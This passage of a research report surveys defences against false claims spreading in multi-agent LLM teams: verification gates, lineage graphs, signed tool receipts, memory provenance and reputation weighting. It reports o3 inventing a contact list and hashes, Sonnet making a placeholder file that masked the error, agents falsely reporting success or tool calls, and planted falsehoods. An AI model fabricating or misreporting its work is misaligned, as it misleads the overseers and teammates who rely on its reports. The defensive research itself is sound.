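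Another of their experiments isolates timing better because nothing was corrected at any stage. A number-matching program found 91.9 per cent of the planted errors in the researcher's output but only 67.1 per cent in the final report. GPT-4o, working without the correct figures, found 72.0 per cent in the researcher's output and 50.9 per cent in the final report. Checking late therefore lowered the share of errors found by 21 to 25 percentage points, which is a large drop but only a little over half of the 42-point gap in the table.

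Early checks find more errors because the claim can still be compared with a source. In the Boeing example, the researcher's false cost figure can be checked directly against the filing, but a checker that sees only the later percentage increase has to work out which figures went into it. An early correction also stops the other agents from building on the mistake.

The gates added only about 0.9 seconds in total, and only one of their 266 interventions rejected a correct value. In 87 of those interventions, however, the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the right one, leaving a gap. Singh and Pawar think these gaps explain most of the fall in rated quality. The rating measured only whether a report was consistent with itself, so a fluent report with a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap. Singh and Pawar propose putting the correct value directly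 into the next agent's context.

The program also had reference values to match against. A team looking for a contact list has none, so its gate would have to query the drive or the form. Singh and Pawar's advice about placement still applies, particularly their recommendation to check a claim before writing it to memory, because every later reader will receive it. In the Village, that would have meant checking before the agents copied the list into their notes.

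### Tracking claims in a lineage graph

Most of what agents tell each other is prose, which a number-matching program can't judge. Xie and colleagues built a defence for such messages that sits between the agents and leaves the pattern of who reads whom unchanged. It keeps a lineage graph, a record of every claim with its source, its time and its links to claims that support or contradict it. Each message goes through the following steps:

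1. A language model splits the message into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately.
2. A second, smaller model compares each claim with those already confirmed in the graph. It marks a claim green if it follows from them, red if it contradicts them, and yellow if neither is the case.
3. A policy decides what to do with the yellow claims. The low-intervention policy passes them on with a tag saying that they are uncertain. The balanced policy verifies those from influential agents, such as the one that summarises or decides, and tags the rest. The strict policy verifies them all.
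4. To verify a claim, the software looks for outside evidence and asks a model to judge it. The claim then turns green or red, or stays yellow if the evidence is inconclusive.
5. If the message contains a red claim, the software holds it back and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it.
6. After a fixed number of retries, the software removes any claim that is still red. It forwards any that is still yellow with a high-risk tag and keeps it out of the confirmed record.

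This procedure would extract the claim "we have a list of 93 contacts" from o3's instruction. No confirmed information would support or contradict the claim, so it would be yellow. Under the strict policy, and perhaps under the balanced one if o3's role as "ops lead" counted as influential, the software would search for the list. If it found nothing, the claim might stay yellow, but it would reach Sonnet with a warning. If Sonnet created the empty file anyway, a later search might find it and turn the claim green. The graph would still show that the claim was older than the file, which is the evidence needed to catch the error.

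Xie and colleagues tested the defence in three frameworks by planting errors, some stated plainly and others presented as company policy or an urgent security fix. They measured success as the share of tasks whose final product did not contain the error. The baseline was self-reflection, in which an agent reviews its own message before sending it.

| Defence | Success rate | Tokens per task | Seconds per task |
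|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 0.32 | 13,212 | 100.6 |
| Lineage graph, low intervention | 0.89 | 20,789 | 149.9 |
| Lineage graph, balanced | 0.93 | 30,947 | 178.5 |
| Lineage graph, strict | 0.94 | 56,314 | 214.6 |

Companies charge for models by the token, a piece of text that a model reads or writes. Most of the benefit comes from low intervention, the cheapest policy. Moving from there to the strict policy adds five percentage points but uses 2.7 times as many tokens. In a separate comparison without any defence, a task took 7,365 tokens and 41 seconds, and 2.2 per cent of the products were free of the error.

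The average of 0.32 for self-reflection combines very different results. Across the three frameworks, it kept plain false claims out of about 85 per cent of products, but kept claims that sounded official or urgent out of only about 6 per cent. Plain claims seldom reached the final product even without self-reflection. An agent that rereads its own message gets no new evidence about whether a supposed company policy is real.

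Detecting an error without blocking it was barely better than no defence. With blocking switched off, the strict policy succeeded in 3.1 per cent of tasks. This agrees with Vaid's finding that agents often copied a teammate's cheat even though the record labelled it as rejected. When the software judged whole messages without splitting them into claims, the success rate was 40 per cent.

The importance of blocking suggests caution about the low-intervention policy, which blocks only claims that contradict something confirmed. Its rate of 0.89 therefore probably means that many of the planted errors conflicted with the task's known requirements. An invented contact list would not contradict anything confirmed, so it would pass with a tag, and stopping it would depend on the next agent taking the tag seriously.

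The results also varied between frameworks. In LangGraph, low intervention succeeded in only 20 per cent of data-analysis tasks when the error was presented as official policy. Even the strict policy succeeded in only 45 per cent of general-knowledge tasks when the error was presented as a security fix. The verifier also relied on a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues had built, whereas a team working in a shared drive would need a verifier that can open the drive.

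### Limiting an unreliable agent's influence

Checks can also produce a record of which agents are often wrong. Jamshidi's defence for groups of agents answering quiz questions uses this record to give each agent a weight, w = 1 / (1 + λH), where H is the share of its recent claims that a verifier found to be false and λ sets how severely to penalise them. If λ is 5, an agent with 20 per cent false claims has half the influence of one with none. The defence also excludes any agent whose share of false claims exceeds a threshold.

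In groups under attack, the full defence cut the share of false claims from 11.8 to 7.2 per cent. Verification alone cut it to 8.9 per cent, weighting alone to 9.7 and isolation alone to 10.4. With the threshold at 20 per cent, the defence disabled an average of 1.2 of the six agents. A threshold of 10 per cent disabled 1.9 of them and left fewer false claims, but lowered the accuracy of the answers from 0.867 to 0.841 because the group lost agents that were mostly right.

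The weights and the threshold both depend on the verifier, so a bad verifier undermines both. When Jamshidi biased the verifier towards accepting false claims, undefended groups ended with more false claims (16.4 per cent in one of the paper's tables, 14.5 in another) than when a single agent planted falsehoods (12.8 per cent in both). The defence cost 17 per cent more than an undefended group and seven times as much as a single agent.

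These questions have known answers. In a shared workspace, such a scheme would work for an agent like o3 if somebody had checked its earlier inventions at the time. It wouldn't have flagged Sonnet, which was usually reliable even though it created the misleading file.

### Signed records of tool calls

Some false claims concern what the agent itself did, such as opening a file or sending an email. The software that runs the agent can easily check these claims, because it carries out every tool call and can keep a log. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) counts a final answer as a fabrication if it reports an action or result that only a tool could have provided but the log contains no tool output. It does not count refusals or statements of intent.

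In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), Basu proposes a stronger version in which the software issues a receipt for every tool call. The receipt records the tool, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, and key facts such as names and prices. The software signs each receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model cannot forge one. The model must label each statement in its answer as a tool result, an inference, a report from an outside source, a finding that something is absent, or an unsupported opinion, and cite a receipt where there is one. The software then compares the statements with the receipts.

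Basu tested this on 1,800 simulated answers in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a false or misleading statement that he had inserted.

| Type of statement | Detected |
|---|---|
| Refers to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Reports finding nothing when there were results | 91.3% |
| Gives a wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
| Gives a wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| Presents an inference as a tool result | 82.3% |
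| Cites a web page the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Each type appeared 200 times, so these rates average 87 per cent, but Basu gives an overall figure of 91 per cent. The results by language average 91 per cent, so one set of results must be wrong. Both figures are far above the 45 per cent that Basu reports for asking the model twice and comparing the answers. The receipts added about 12 milliseconds, while the second answer took several seconds.

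The system also flagged 4 per cent of the correct answers, and such false alarms can make up a large share of all alarms when false reports are rare. In Advani's customer-service conversations, about one closing message in 16 falsely reported success. Among 1,600 closing messages, a detector with Basu's overall rates would catch 91 of the 100 false ones and flag 60 of the 1,500 true ones, so about two in five of its alarms would be mistaken.

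Receipts would have exposed o3's SHA-256 hashes, because no log would have shown a program computing them. They would not have exposed Sonnet's file, because an agent that listed the drive's contents would have received a genuine receipt showing a file with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. Basu acknowledges that a receipt proves only what the tool returned, not that the underlying data are correct.

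A valid receipt can also be attached to the wrong claim. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a format that ties together, in a single record, the exact words of a claim, the passage it cites, the version of the source and the sequence of actions that led to the claim. The software caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to move a valid part of one record into another. When the researchers moved a citation to a different claim, the single record caught 99 per cent of cases, while a citation with a separate log caught 18 per cent.

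A valid receipt still doesn't show that the passage supports the claim. A word-matching test accepted all 16 unsupported claims that Hu and colleagues had written to share words with their sources. A better test, which compared meaning, still accepted 7.3 per cent of the unsupported claims in a set that people had labelled. Sonnet 4.5 made this kind of mistake with Heifer's email. The email was real, and a receipt for it would have been valid, but the email did not say that Heifer had validated the tool.

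Receipts can also help honest agents. Sethi and colleagues found that agents report a failed call more reliably when the tool signals the failure. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes an interface that compares each result with what the tool is supposed to return. If they don't match, the interface leaves the raw result in place and adds a note giving the expected and observed results, so the agent has an explicit sign of failure to report.

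All these records depend on the software that keeps them. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an action sign a receipt for it instead. For the agent that put an unfinished flight booking in a user's calendar as "confirmed", the airline would sign the receipt. Outside services would have to cooperate, and the standards are still drafts.

### Memory that records where a claim came from

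Receipts cover one session, but a false belief can last for weeks in notes. Kozobarich reports that GPT-5.4, one of the Village's agents, observed that a stale note "bends shared understanding for everyone who reads it later". *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents' actions can be traced, calls provenance in memory underdeveloped. It recommends storing each item with its source, when it was written, its later changes and uses, and any event that invalidated it.

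In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial memory service that keeps such records. They stored 50 chains of four entries, with each entry linked to the one it was based on, and traced every chain back to its start. All 50 were complete and had the right authors recorded, and each step took a median of 291 milliseconds. Tracing a claim to its first mention can therefore take about a second once the links exist. But the test program supplied the links, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would record its sources correctly. Several of the researchers work for the company that runs the service.

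The results on contradictions are less reassuring. The service rejects new entries that closely resemble existing ones. In a test where pairs of entries disagreed about the same fact, it rejected 206 of 400 entries. Many of these had identical wording, partly because the test texts lacked variety. But such a filter might also discard a correction as a duplicate, because "the contact list does not exist" is worded almost the same as "the contact list exists". When both entries in a pair were accepted, the newer one always replaced the older. This is right for an address that has changed, but it would also let a new hallucination replace an accurate record.

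Agents may not know which of their notes influenced a new one, so *MemLineage* (2026) links each new entry to everything in the model's context at the time, rather than relying on the agent's account. Much of that context is irrelevant, so the software then estimates how much each item contributed, for example by asking another model. The entries are kept in a log that nobody can delete from unnoticed. *MemMark* (2026) explains why that matters. If a source label is stored next to the memory it describes, anyone who can change one can change the other. An agent that rewrites its own notes could therefore alter the label without any bad intent.

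*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) keeps facts copied from a source apart from the agent's inferences, so an inference can't overwrite a fact. "I think 93 people answered" would stay stored as an inference no matter how many times the agent shortened it.

Provenance can also make a correction reach everything that depends on the error. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues study agents that publish software and remember which items have passed a security check. A library may pass because a component passed, and the component because its signing key was valid. If a user later mentions that the key has been revoked, an ordinary memory still lists the library as having passed, with no reference to the key.

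The Tether system stores with each result the exact version of each item it depended on. Before an agent reads its memory, the software follows these links through the whole store. If anything a result depends on has failed or has a newer version, the software changes the result's status from "passed" to "unsettled", which signals the agent to check again. With an ordinary memory, agents published 62 per cent of the items that had become unsafe because of a failure elsewhere. With Tether, they published 0.3 per cent, and they needed 37 per cent fewer checks than agents that verified everything. Discarding every stored result after any failure was equally safe but took 32 per cent more checks than Tether.

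All the notes in these experiments were true when the agents wrote them, but the contact list was false from the start. The same links would still have helped Opus 4.6 find the handbook files that repeated a false belief. But agents have to record what each note depends on, and this was harder when the history mentioned an item's dependencies in a different session from its check. Tether's rate of unsafe publication then rose to between 9.4 and 22.1 per cent. A list invented from nothing would have no dependencies to record, but the empty field would itself be a reason to check it.

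### Claims that checks can't reach

Some claims can't be checked against any record, such as a claim about a deleted file on a drive that keeps no history. Others, such as "we have a list somewhere", are too vague to refute by searching. The best available response is to ask whoever made the claim for a location and treat the claim as unsupported if they can't give one.

Other claims pass the check because the record is wrong or the agents have changed it. If a sign-up form lost responses, its count would be too low, but every receipt for that count would be valid. The invented package "react-codeshift" now passes an existence check because Eriksen registered the name. Only the registration date shows that the instructions to use the package were written before it existed.

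Interpretations are the hardest to check, because agents can agree on all the facts and still draw a false conclusion. In the loan affair, agents could have used a log to confirm that several people wrote to Opus 4.6 about repayment on the same afternoon. But no tool could look up those people's motives, which determined whether the messages were a coordinated pressure campaign.

### When a check is worth the cost

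A check is worthwhile if p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the claim is false, d is the chance that the check would expose a false claim, L is the time lost by acting on a false claim, and c is the time the check takes. The search for the contact list took four agents about eight hours each, or about 1,920 minutes in total. If opening the supposed file takes one minute and has an 80 per cent chance of exposing the error, it is worthwhile when more than one such claim in 1,536 is false. A ten-minute investigation of where the claim came from, with the same chance of exposing the error, would be worthwhile if more than one in 154 were false.

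The loss is rarely this large, and checking uses time and tokens even when a claim is true. The strict lineage-graph policy used four times as many tokens as self-reflection, which suggests that an agent that investigated every statement would get little else done. Checks that take milliseconds, such as comparing a report with the log of tool calls, can run all the time. Checks that take more time or tokens make most sense just before a claim becomes harder to undo, for instance when an agent is about to write it into shared memory, assign work based on it or send it outside the team.

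Creating a replacement for something missing also belongs on that list. Making an empty file is quick and looks harmless, but it removes the easiest way to find out that the original never existed. Sonnet could have reported that it had found no list and asked o3 where it had seen one. Even if o3 had invented an answer, the other agents would have had a specific location to check, and a search by name would still have found nothing.

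## Can agents learn when to doubt each other?

When an agent can't check another agent's claim, or checking would take too many resources, it has to decide how much to trust the claim. Researchers have tried to improve that decision by changing agents' instructions, training the agents, and giving them records of how reliable other agents have been. They tested mostly on quiz questions, where an agent has some relevant knowledge of its own.

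### Instructions to doubt the group

Xu and colleagues, whose Mandela study showed agents giving up correct answers under group pressure, also tested two defensive prompts. "Cognitive anchoring" tells the agent to settle on an answer from its own knowledge, compare the group's claims with that answer, and change it only with a justification. "Source scrutiny" tells the agent to act as a sceptical detective and study how the group argues, noting who started the claim, who added details and who merely agreed. The agent must also rate the group's credibility from 1 to 10 and treat a perfectly coordinated consensus as a warning sign.

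Both prompts worked well on GPT-4o. The table gives its reality shift rate, the percentage of its correct answers that it gave up.

| Situation | No defence | Cognitive anchoring | Source scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic group, immediate answer | 46.0 | 17.8 | 26.5 |
| Group with assigned roles, immediate answer | 56.0 | 17.0 | 25.2 |
| Group with assigned roles, answer from own summary | 33.6 | 15.2 | 14.5 |

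On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini's rate under role-based pressure fell from 41.97 per cent to 15.41 with anchoring and 19.34 with scrutiny.

Part of the gain may come from the answer format. Without a defence, the agent had to give only its choice. Both defensive prompts made it first write an answer based only on its own knowledge, then a rationale. The group was also wrong every time in these tests, so an agent that ignored the group would have scored perfectly.

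Anchoring has a more basic limit when the claim concerns a file, because an agent that has never opened the shared drive has no knowledge of its contents to anchor on. If the prompt demands an initial answer, the agent can only judge what is likely, and it will probably guess that a contact list exists because most events have one. The rule about justifying a change of mind would help only if the agent started from "I haven't seen this file" and required evidence before changing that position. Source scrutiny suits the problem better because it involves checking who first made the claim. But it is meant to detect coordinated persuasion, and the Village agents who repeated o3's claim were apparently sincere.

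An agent asked to analyse the evidence may not base its answer on it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examined the written reasoning of agents that had received a wrong answer from another agent. Some cited the correct evidence and then adopted the wrong answer.

### Training agents to resist

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B, training the finished model further on new examples. In 1,000 of these, taken from cases in which the defensive prompts had succeeded, an agent resisted a false story. In another 1,000, an agent accepted help from the group. The group corrected the agent's mistake in half of these and added detail to a correct answer in the other half.

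Training the model only to resist other agents cut its reality shift rate under role-based pressure from 99.5 to 18.2 per cent. This rate is the share of questions the model answers correctly alone but gets wrong in a group. The training also made the model reject good advice, with a rate of 38.5 per cent when the other agents supported the correct answer. Training it both to resist wrong answers and to accept correct ones gave rates of 21.5 per cent when the other agents were wrong and 1.1 per cent when they were right.

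An agent that simply ignored its colleagues would have kept its correct answers and scored zero, so the 38.5 per cent suggests that this model moved away from whatever the group said, even when the group agreed with it. The measure leaves out the case that mattered most in the Village, where the agent is wrong and somebody tells it the truth. The mixed training set contained 500 examples of that kind, but a low rate on questions the model already knew doesn't show that it learned from them.

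How much training can achieve depends partly on what causes the deference. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute it largely to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which companies reward models for answers that people like. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo found the same pattern in base models from four families, which have not had this training, and concluded that alignment training reduces the problem somewhat. If they are right, gentler feedback training would not remove the deference, and developers would have to deliberately teach models to resist.

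### More doubt or better doubt?

Anthropic's experiments with the lying scout and the scattered facts suggest that agents need to balance trust and doubt, since more general scepticism would fix one failure and worsen the other. Anthropic argues that people handle this by making trust conditional, with help from their institutions. Concern for reputation discourages manipulation. Courts discount the testimony of witnesses who have something to gain, but they protect a lone witness. Peer review sets an author's claims against a dissenting reviewer's. These arrangements change people's incentives and catch misplaced trust or distrust, without making anyone a better judge of the truth. Agents have few equivalents, and usually have "no colleague who remembers them".

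Any given model faces this trade-off, but a better model can improve on both sides at once, as Claude Mythos 5 did. The comparison with institutions also fits deliberate deception better than honest mistakes. The risk of a bad reputation can deter an agent that knows it is deceiving others, but o3 seems to have believed in its own list, so a bad reputation could have helped only by warning the other agents.

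Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, shows why it is hard to build a filter that stops a model from abandoning correct answers but still lets it abandon wrong ones. The filter has to determine whether the original answer was correct, and without outside information it can't do that any better than the model can judge its own answers.

Hu measured that sense with AUROC, which here is the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Six model families scored between 0.64 and 0.89. A filter based on confidence could block about 95 per cent of harmful changes, but only by blocking most of the helpful ones too. The reasons that models wrote for changing their answers scored 0.46, so they were useless as a guide.

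Hu's agents saw only how many others disagreed and sometimes how confident those others were, but no arguments, so a real discussion might give a filter more information to use. But when an agent has never seen the contact list, its sense of whether it is right should be close to worthless, because its first opinion was a guess. Hu recommends supplying information before the agent revises its answer, for example from an outside verifier. For a file, that means opening the folder to check whether the file is there.

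### Keeping a record of who has been right

Past reliability is another source of outside information. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song et al., 2026) splits the agent's task into two stages. First the agent reads only the history of five earlier rounds and writes a profile of each peer. Then it receives the new question, its peers' answers and the profiles it wrote. Because the agent writes the profiles before it sees the new answers, a persuasive answer can't influence the profile of the peer that gave it.

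In the hardest test, one colleague was always right and three gave plausible wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on 40 difficult science questions rose from 90 to 100 per cent, a gain of four questions, when it saw only the colleagues' answers. When the colleagues were ordinary models trying to answer correctly, the profiles helped less, and Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on the same questions fell from 92.5 to 85 per cent.

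Profiles can also lead other agents to adopt a reliable agent's first mistake. When Zhou and colleagues made the historically reliable agent wrong and an unreliable one right, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40 per cent.

*Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) keeps a running record instead. After each task, it slightly reduces the weight of the old record and adds a positive or negative mark for each agent, filed by type of task. It also tracks which agents tend to be right or wrong together. When the history clearly showed that a different agent had become the reliable one, the record raised a small model's accuracy from 46.2 to 71.1 per cent. When half of the history favoured one agent and half another, four of the five models did worse with the record than without it.

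Filing claims by type matters because an agent can be reliable overall but unreliable about one type of claim. A standard method called Beta reputation estimates an agent's reliability as (t + 1) / (t + f + 2), where t is the number of its claims that proved true and f the number that proved false. As an invented example, suppose the other agents had checked 22 of o3's claims and found all of them true except the two about the budget and the phone. Its score would be 21/24, or 88 per cent, which looks trustworthy. If the record for claims about the team's resources contained only those two claims, its score there would be 1/4, or 25 per cent.

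An agent can also build a good record and then exploit it by lying. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines each agent's history with an assessment of its current answer, and limits the total influence of agents that run on the same model. When some agents attacked the group, this system answered 61.95 per cent of mathematics problems correctly, compared with 54.37 per cent for the best alternative. Without an attack, it also did better on those problems, but its results on other tasks were mixed.

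These records depend on someone establishing afterwards who was right. Feng and colleagues' system receives the correct answers from outside, and its accuracy rises as it gets more of them. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) partly avoid this problem by ranking agents on how readily they give in. The researchers compare each model's answer to a neutral question with its response when a user asserts something else. Six open-weight models then discussed questions on which a user had endorsed a wrong answer. Showing the models the rankings raised the accuracy of their final majority answer by 10.5 percentage points, and real rankings worked better than random ones.

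The experiment doesn't show whether the rankings would make agents too quick to reject a correct claim, because the user was always wrong. Ranking agents by deference might have identified the ones that went along with o3, but not necessarily o3 itself, whose main fault was making things up.

A reputation is also a shared record, so it can be false. The Village agent that recorded a false accusation against Claude Code gave Claude Code a bad reputation it didn't deserve. As a partial safeguard, *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes letting reports from others adjust, but not outweigh, an agent's own observations of a colleague.

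### Getting agents to voice their doubts

A group can't benefit from doubt that its members keep to themselves. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) model this with three rates in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*. The withholding rate, c, is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway. The internalisation rate, a, is how often such an agent also comes to believe that answer. The net correction rate, γ, measures how much more often disagreement moves agents towards the right answer than away from it.

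Suppose only a few members are right. Those who speak up win others over at a rate of (1 − c)γ, while the group loses correct members at a rate of ca. The correct minority grows if the first quantity is larger, which happens when c is below a critical value:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, c* is about 0.55, so the minority can prevail as long as its members hide their views less than 55 per cent of the time. If a rises to 0.9, c* falls to 0.4.

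The model's predictions broadly matched the results of tests in which each agent held some private clues. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and made discussion more useful, while telling them to value cohesion had the opposite effect. But when Mansuri and colleagues forced agents to state their private answers, only one of four language models, GPT-4o-mini, improved. The other three were already stating their private answers.

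Turning off the models' step-by-step reasoning also made discussion more useful. With reasoning on, agents often voiced disagreement but were more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately, and they tended to share only the clues that supported their own view. A stronger reasoning model may therefore not be more independent of the other agents.

Dissent would have helped less with the contact list. The correction rate γ is positive only if reconsidering tends to lead agents to the truth. Reconsidering whether a file exists without looking for it doesn't tend to do that, so γ and c* are both about zero. In that situation, dissent helps if it prompts someone to look for the file, or if the dissenter has already looked.

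Researchers disagree about what agents privately believe when they conform. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal representations of four open-weight models and found that agents that had yielded to a unanimous majority still represented the premise behind their original answer. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse, with agents often adopting a false answer privately without endorsing it publicly. In groups of ten, a single hostile agent that kept repeating a false answer left 44.8 per cent of the others holding it at the end, compared with 0.6 per cent without an attacker. With three hostile agents, the others privately gave the false answer in 51.6 per cent of turns but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7 per cent.

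The results may differ because one study pressured agents with a unanimous majority and the other with a persistent minority. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because an instruction to speak honestly helps agents that are hiding a correct answer, but agents that have privately accepted a false one would only spread it more openly. Anyone monitoring the discussion in Huang and colleagues' experiment would also have badly underestimated how far the claim had spread.

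Another option is to assign an agent to disagree. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) describes prompts that place each agent on an eight-point scale, from a troublemaker that readily disagrees to a peacemaker that values harmony over accuracy. A troublemaker might get a claim examined, but an agent told to object will also object to true claims, so its objection alone is little evidence that a claim is false. An agent assigned to check claims, with access to the folder, would be more useful.

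### Mixing different models

Hu's results suggest that mixing different models isn't enough to keep a group from choosing wrong answers, although different models should share fewer errors than copies of one model. On a test of common misconceptions, mixed groups of small open-weight models scored 0.60 to 0.66, while their best members scored 0.71 to 0.77. On hard questions, the majority outvoted a correct minority 71 to 100 per cent of the time, but these figures come from only about 5 to 21 cases each. Increasing the group from six to 24 agents made no difference.

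Variety did help in one respect, since agents that faced a unanimous wrong panel made about 2.2 times as many harmful changes as agents that faced a mixed one. A second model is therefore most useful if it answers before it reads the others' answers. The Village's four agents ran on different models, but three of them had nothing of their own to compare with o3's claim.

### What the Village's operators tried

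The operators' most direct measure was to correct agents in the chat. Kozobarich reports that the agents usually accept corrections from people, and the search for the list ended around the time of Binksmith's message. But some corrections didn't last. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted in December 2025 that the bugs it had reported were mostly misclicks, then went back to reporting them as bugs.

Tekofsky describes a goal from the summer of 2025 in which the agents gave each other "therapy nudges" to stop repeating themselves and to check where a bug came from. According to AI Digest, o3 asked the other agents to use this nudge: "Ground-truth check—can anyone else reproduce this, or is it just me?"

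That question is useful for a button, because an agent on another computer can try it and get a different result. It is less useful for a missing list, because another failed search wouldn't show whether the list had ever existed. The nudges also had no obvious lasting effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was still cataloguing supposed bugs months later.

The operators removed o3 at the end of November 2025, after it had repeatedly spread false information for months. This stopped the most frequent source of inventions, but other agents later accepted the hidden egg message and the story of the pressure campaign. It is unknown how much of the later improvement came from o3's absence. Removing an agent also doesn't remove its documents, and o3 spent part of its last day rebuilding an archive to hand over to the others.

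o3 also agreed to all 51 requests the other agents made of it, so they were not agreeing only because o3 was asking. If agreeing is the normal response in the group, the next confident agent may meet as little resistance as o3 did.

Later, the operators gave agents a way to search the Village's history. An agent could use it to find out who first mentioned a file and whether anyone had reported opening it. Kozobarich writes that agents do not routinely use the search, so its effect on false beliefs is unknown. The search would probably help more if the software ran it automatically when an agent was about to record a claim.

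None of these measures was a controlled test, because the operators had no second Village without the measure for comparison.

### Using one agent instead

An agent working alone can't mislead other agents. If o3 had worked alone and searched for its list just as long, the search would have taken about eight agent-hours instead of 32. The operators' few trials also support using a single agent, which typically did about as well as the whole group. So does Bertalanič and Fortuna's comparison, in which copies of a model that corrected their own answers in isolation did better than copies that debated without guidance.

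This is a strong argument against adding agents by default, but a weaker one against teams in general, because Tekofsky gives no figures for the trials and the Village's goals rarely required the agents to divide the work.

Sharing information has sometimes helped agents. In a Village computer game competition, some agents announced which games they were doing well at, and the agents that copied them scored higher than they would have alone. When the operators repeated the goal without a shared chat, agents stayed with the first game they happened to pick.

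Anthropic compared two ways of using many agents to find security flaws in software. A group of 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents that shared a forum found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. The group used about four times as much text, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the code the independent agents had been told to search. Within that code, the two methods used about the same amount of text per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so running both was worthwhile.

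The flaw-hunters didn't depend on each other's results, and a separate agent judged each submission. A team building one product from shared files has neither protection unless someone adds it. When the work can be split, agents can keep much of the benefit by working separately and exchanging evidence at the end.

If o3 had worked alone, it would still have believed its own placeholders, and no other agent would have been there to look elsewhere, as Opus did when it opened the sign-up form's record of responses.
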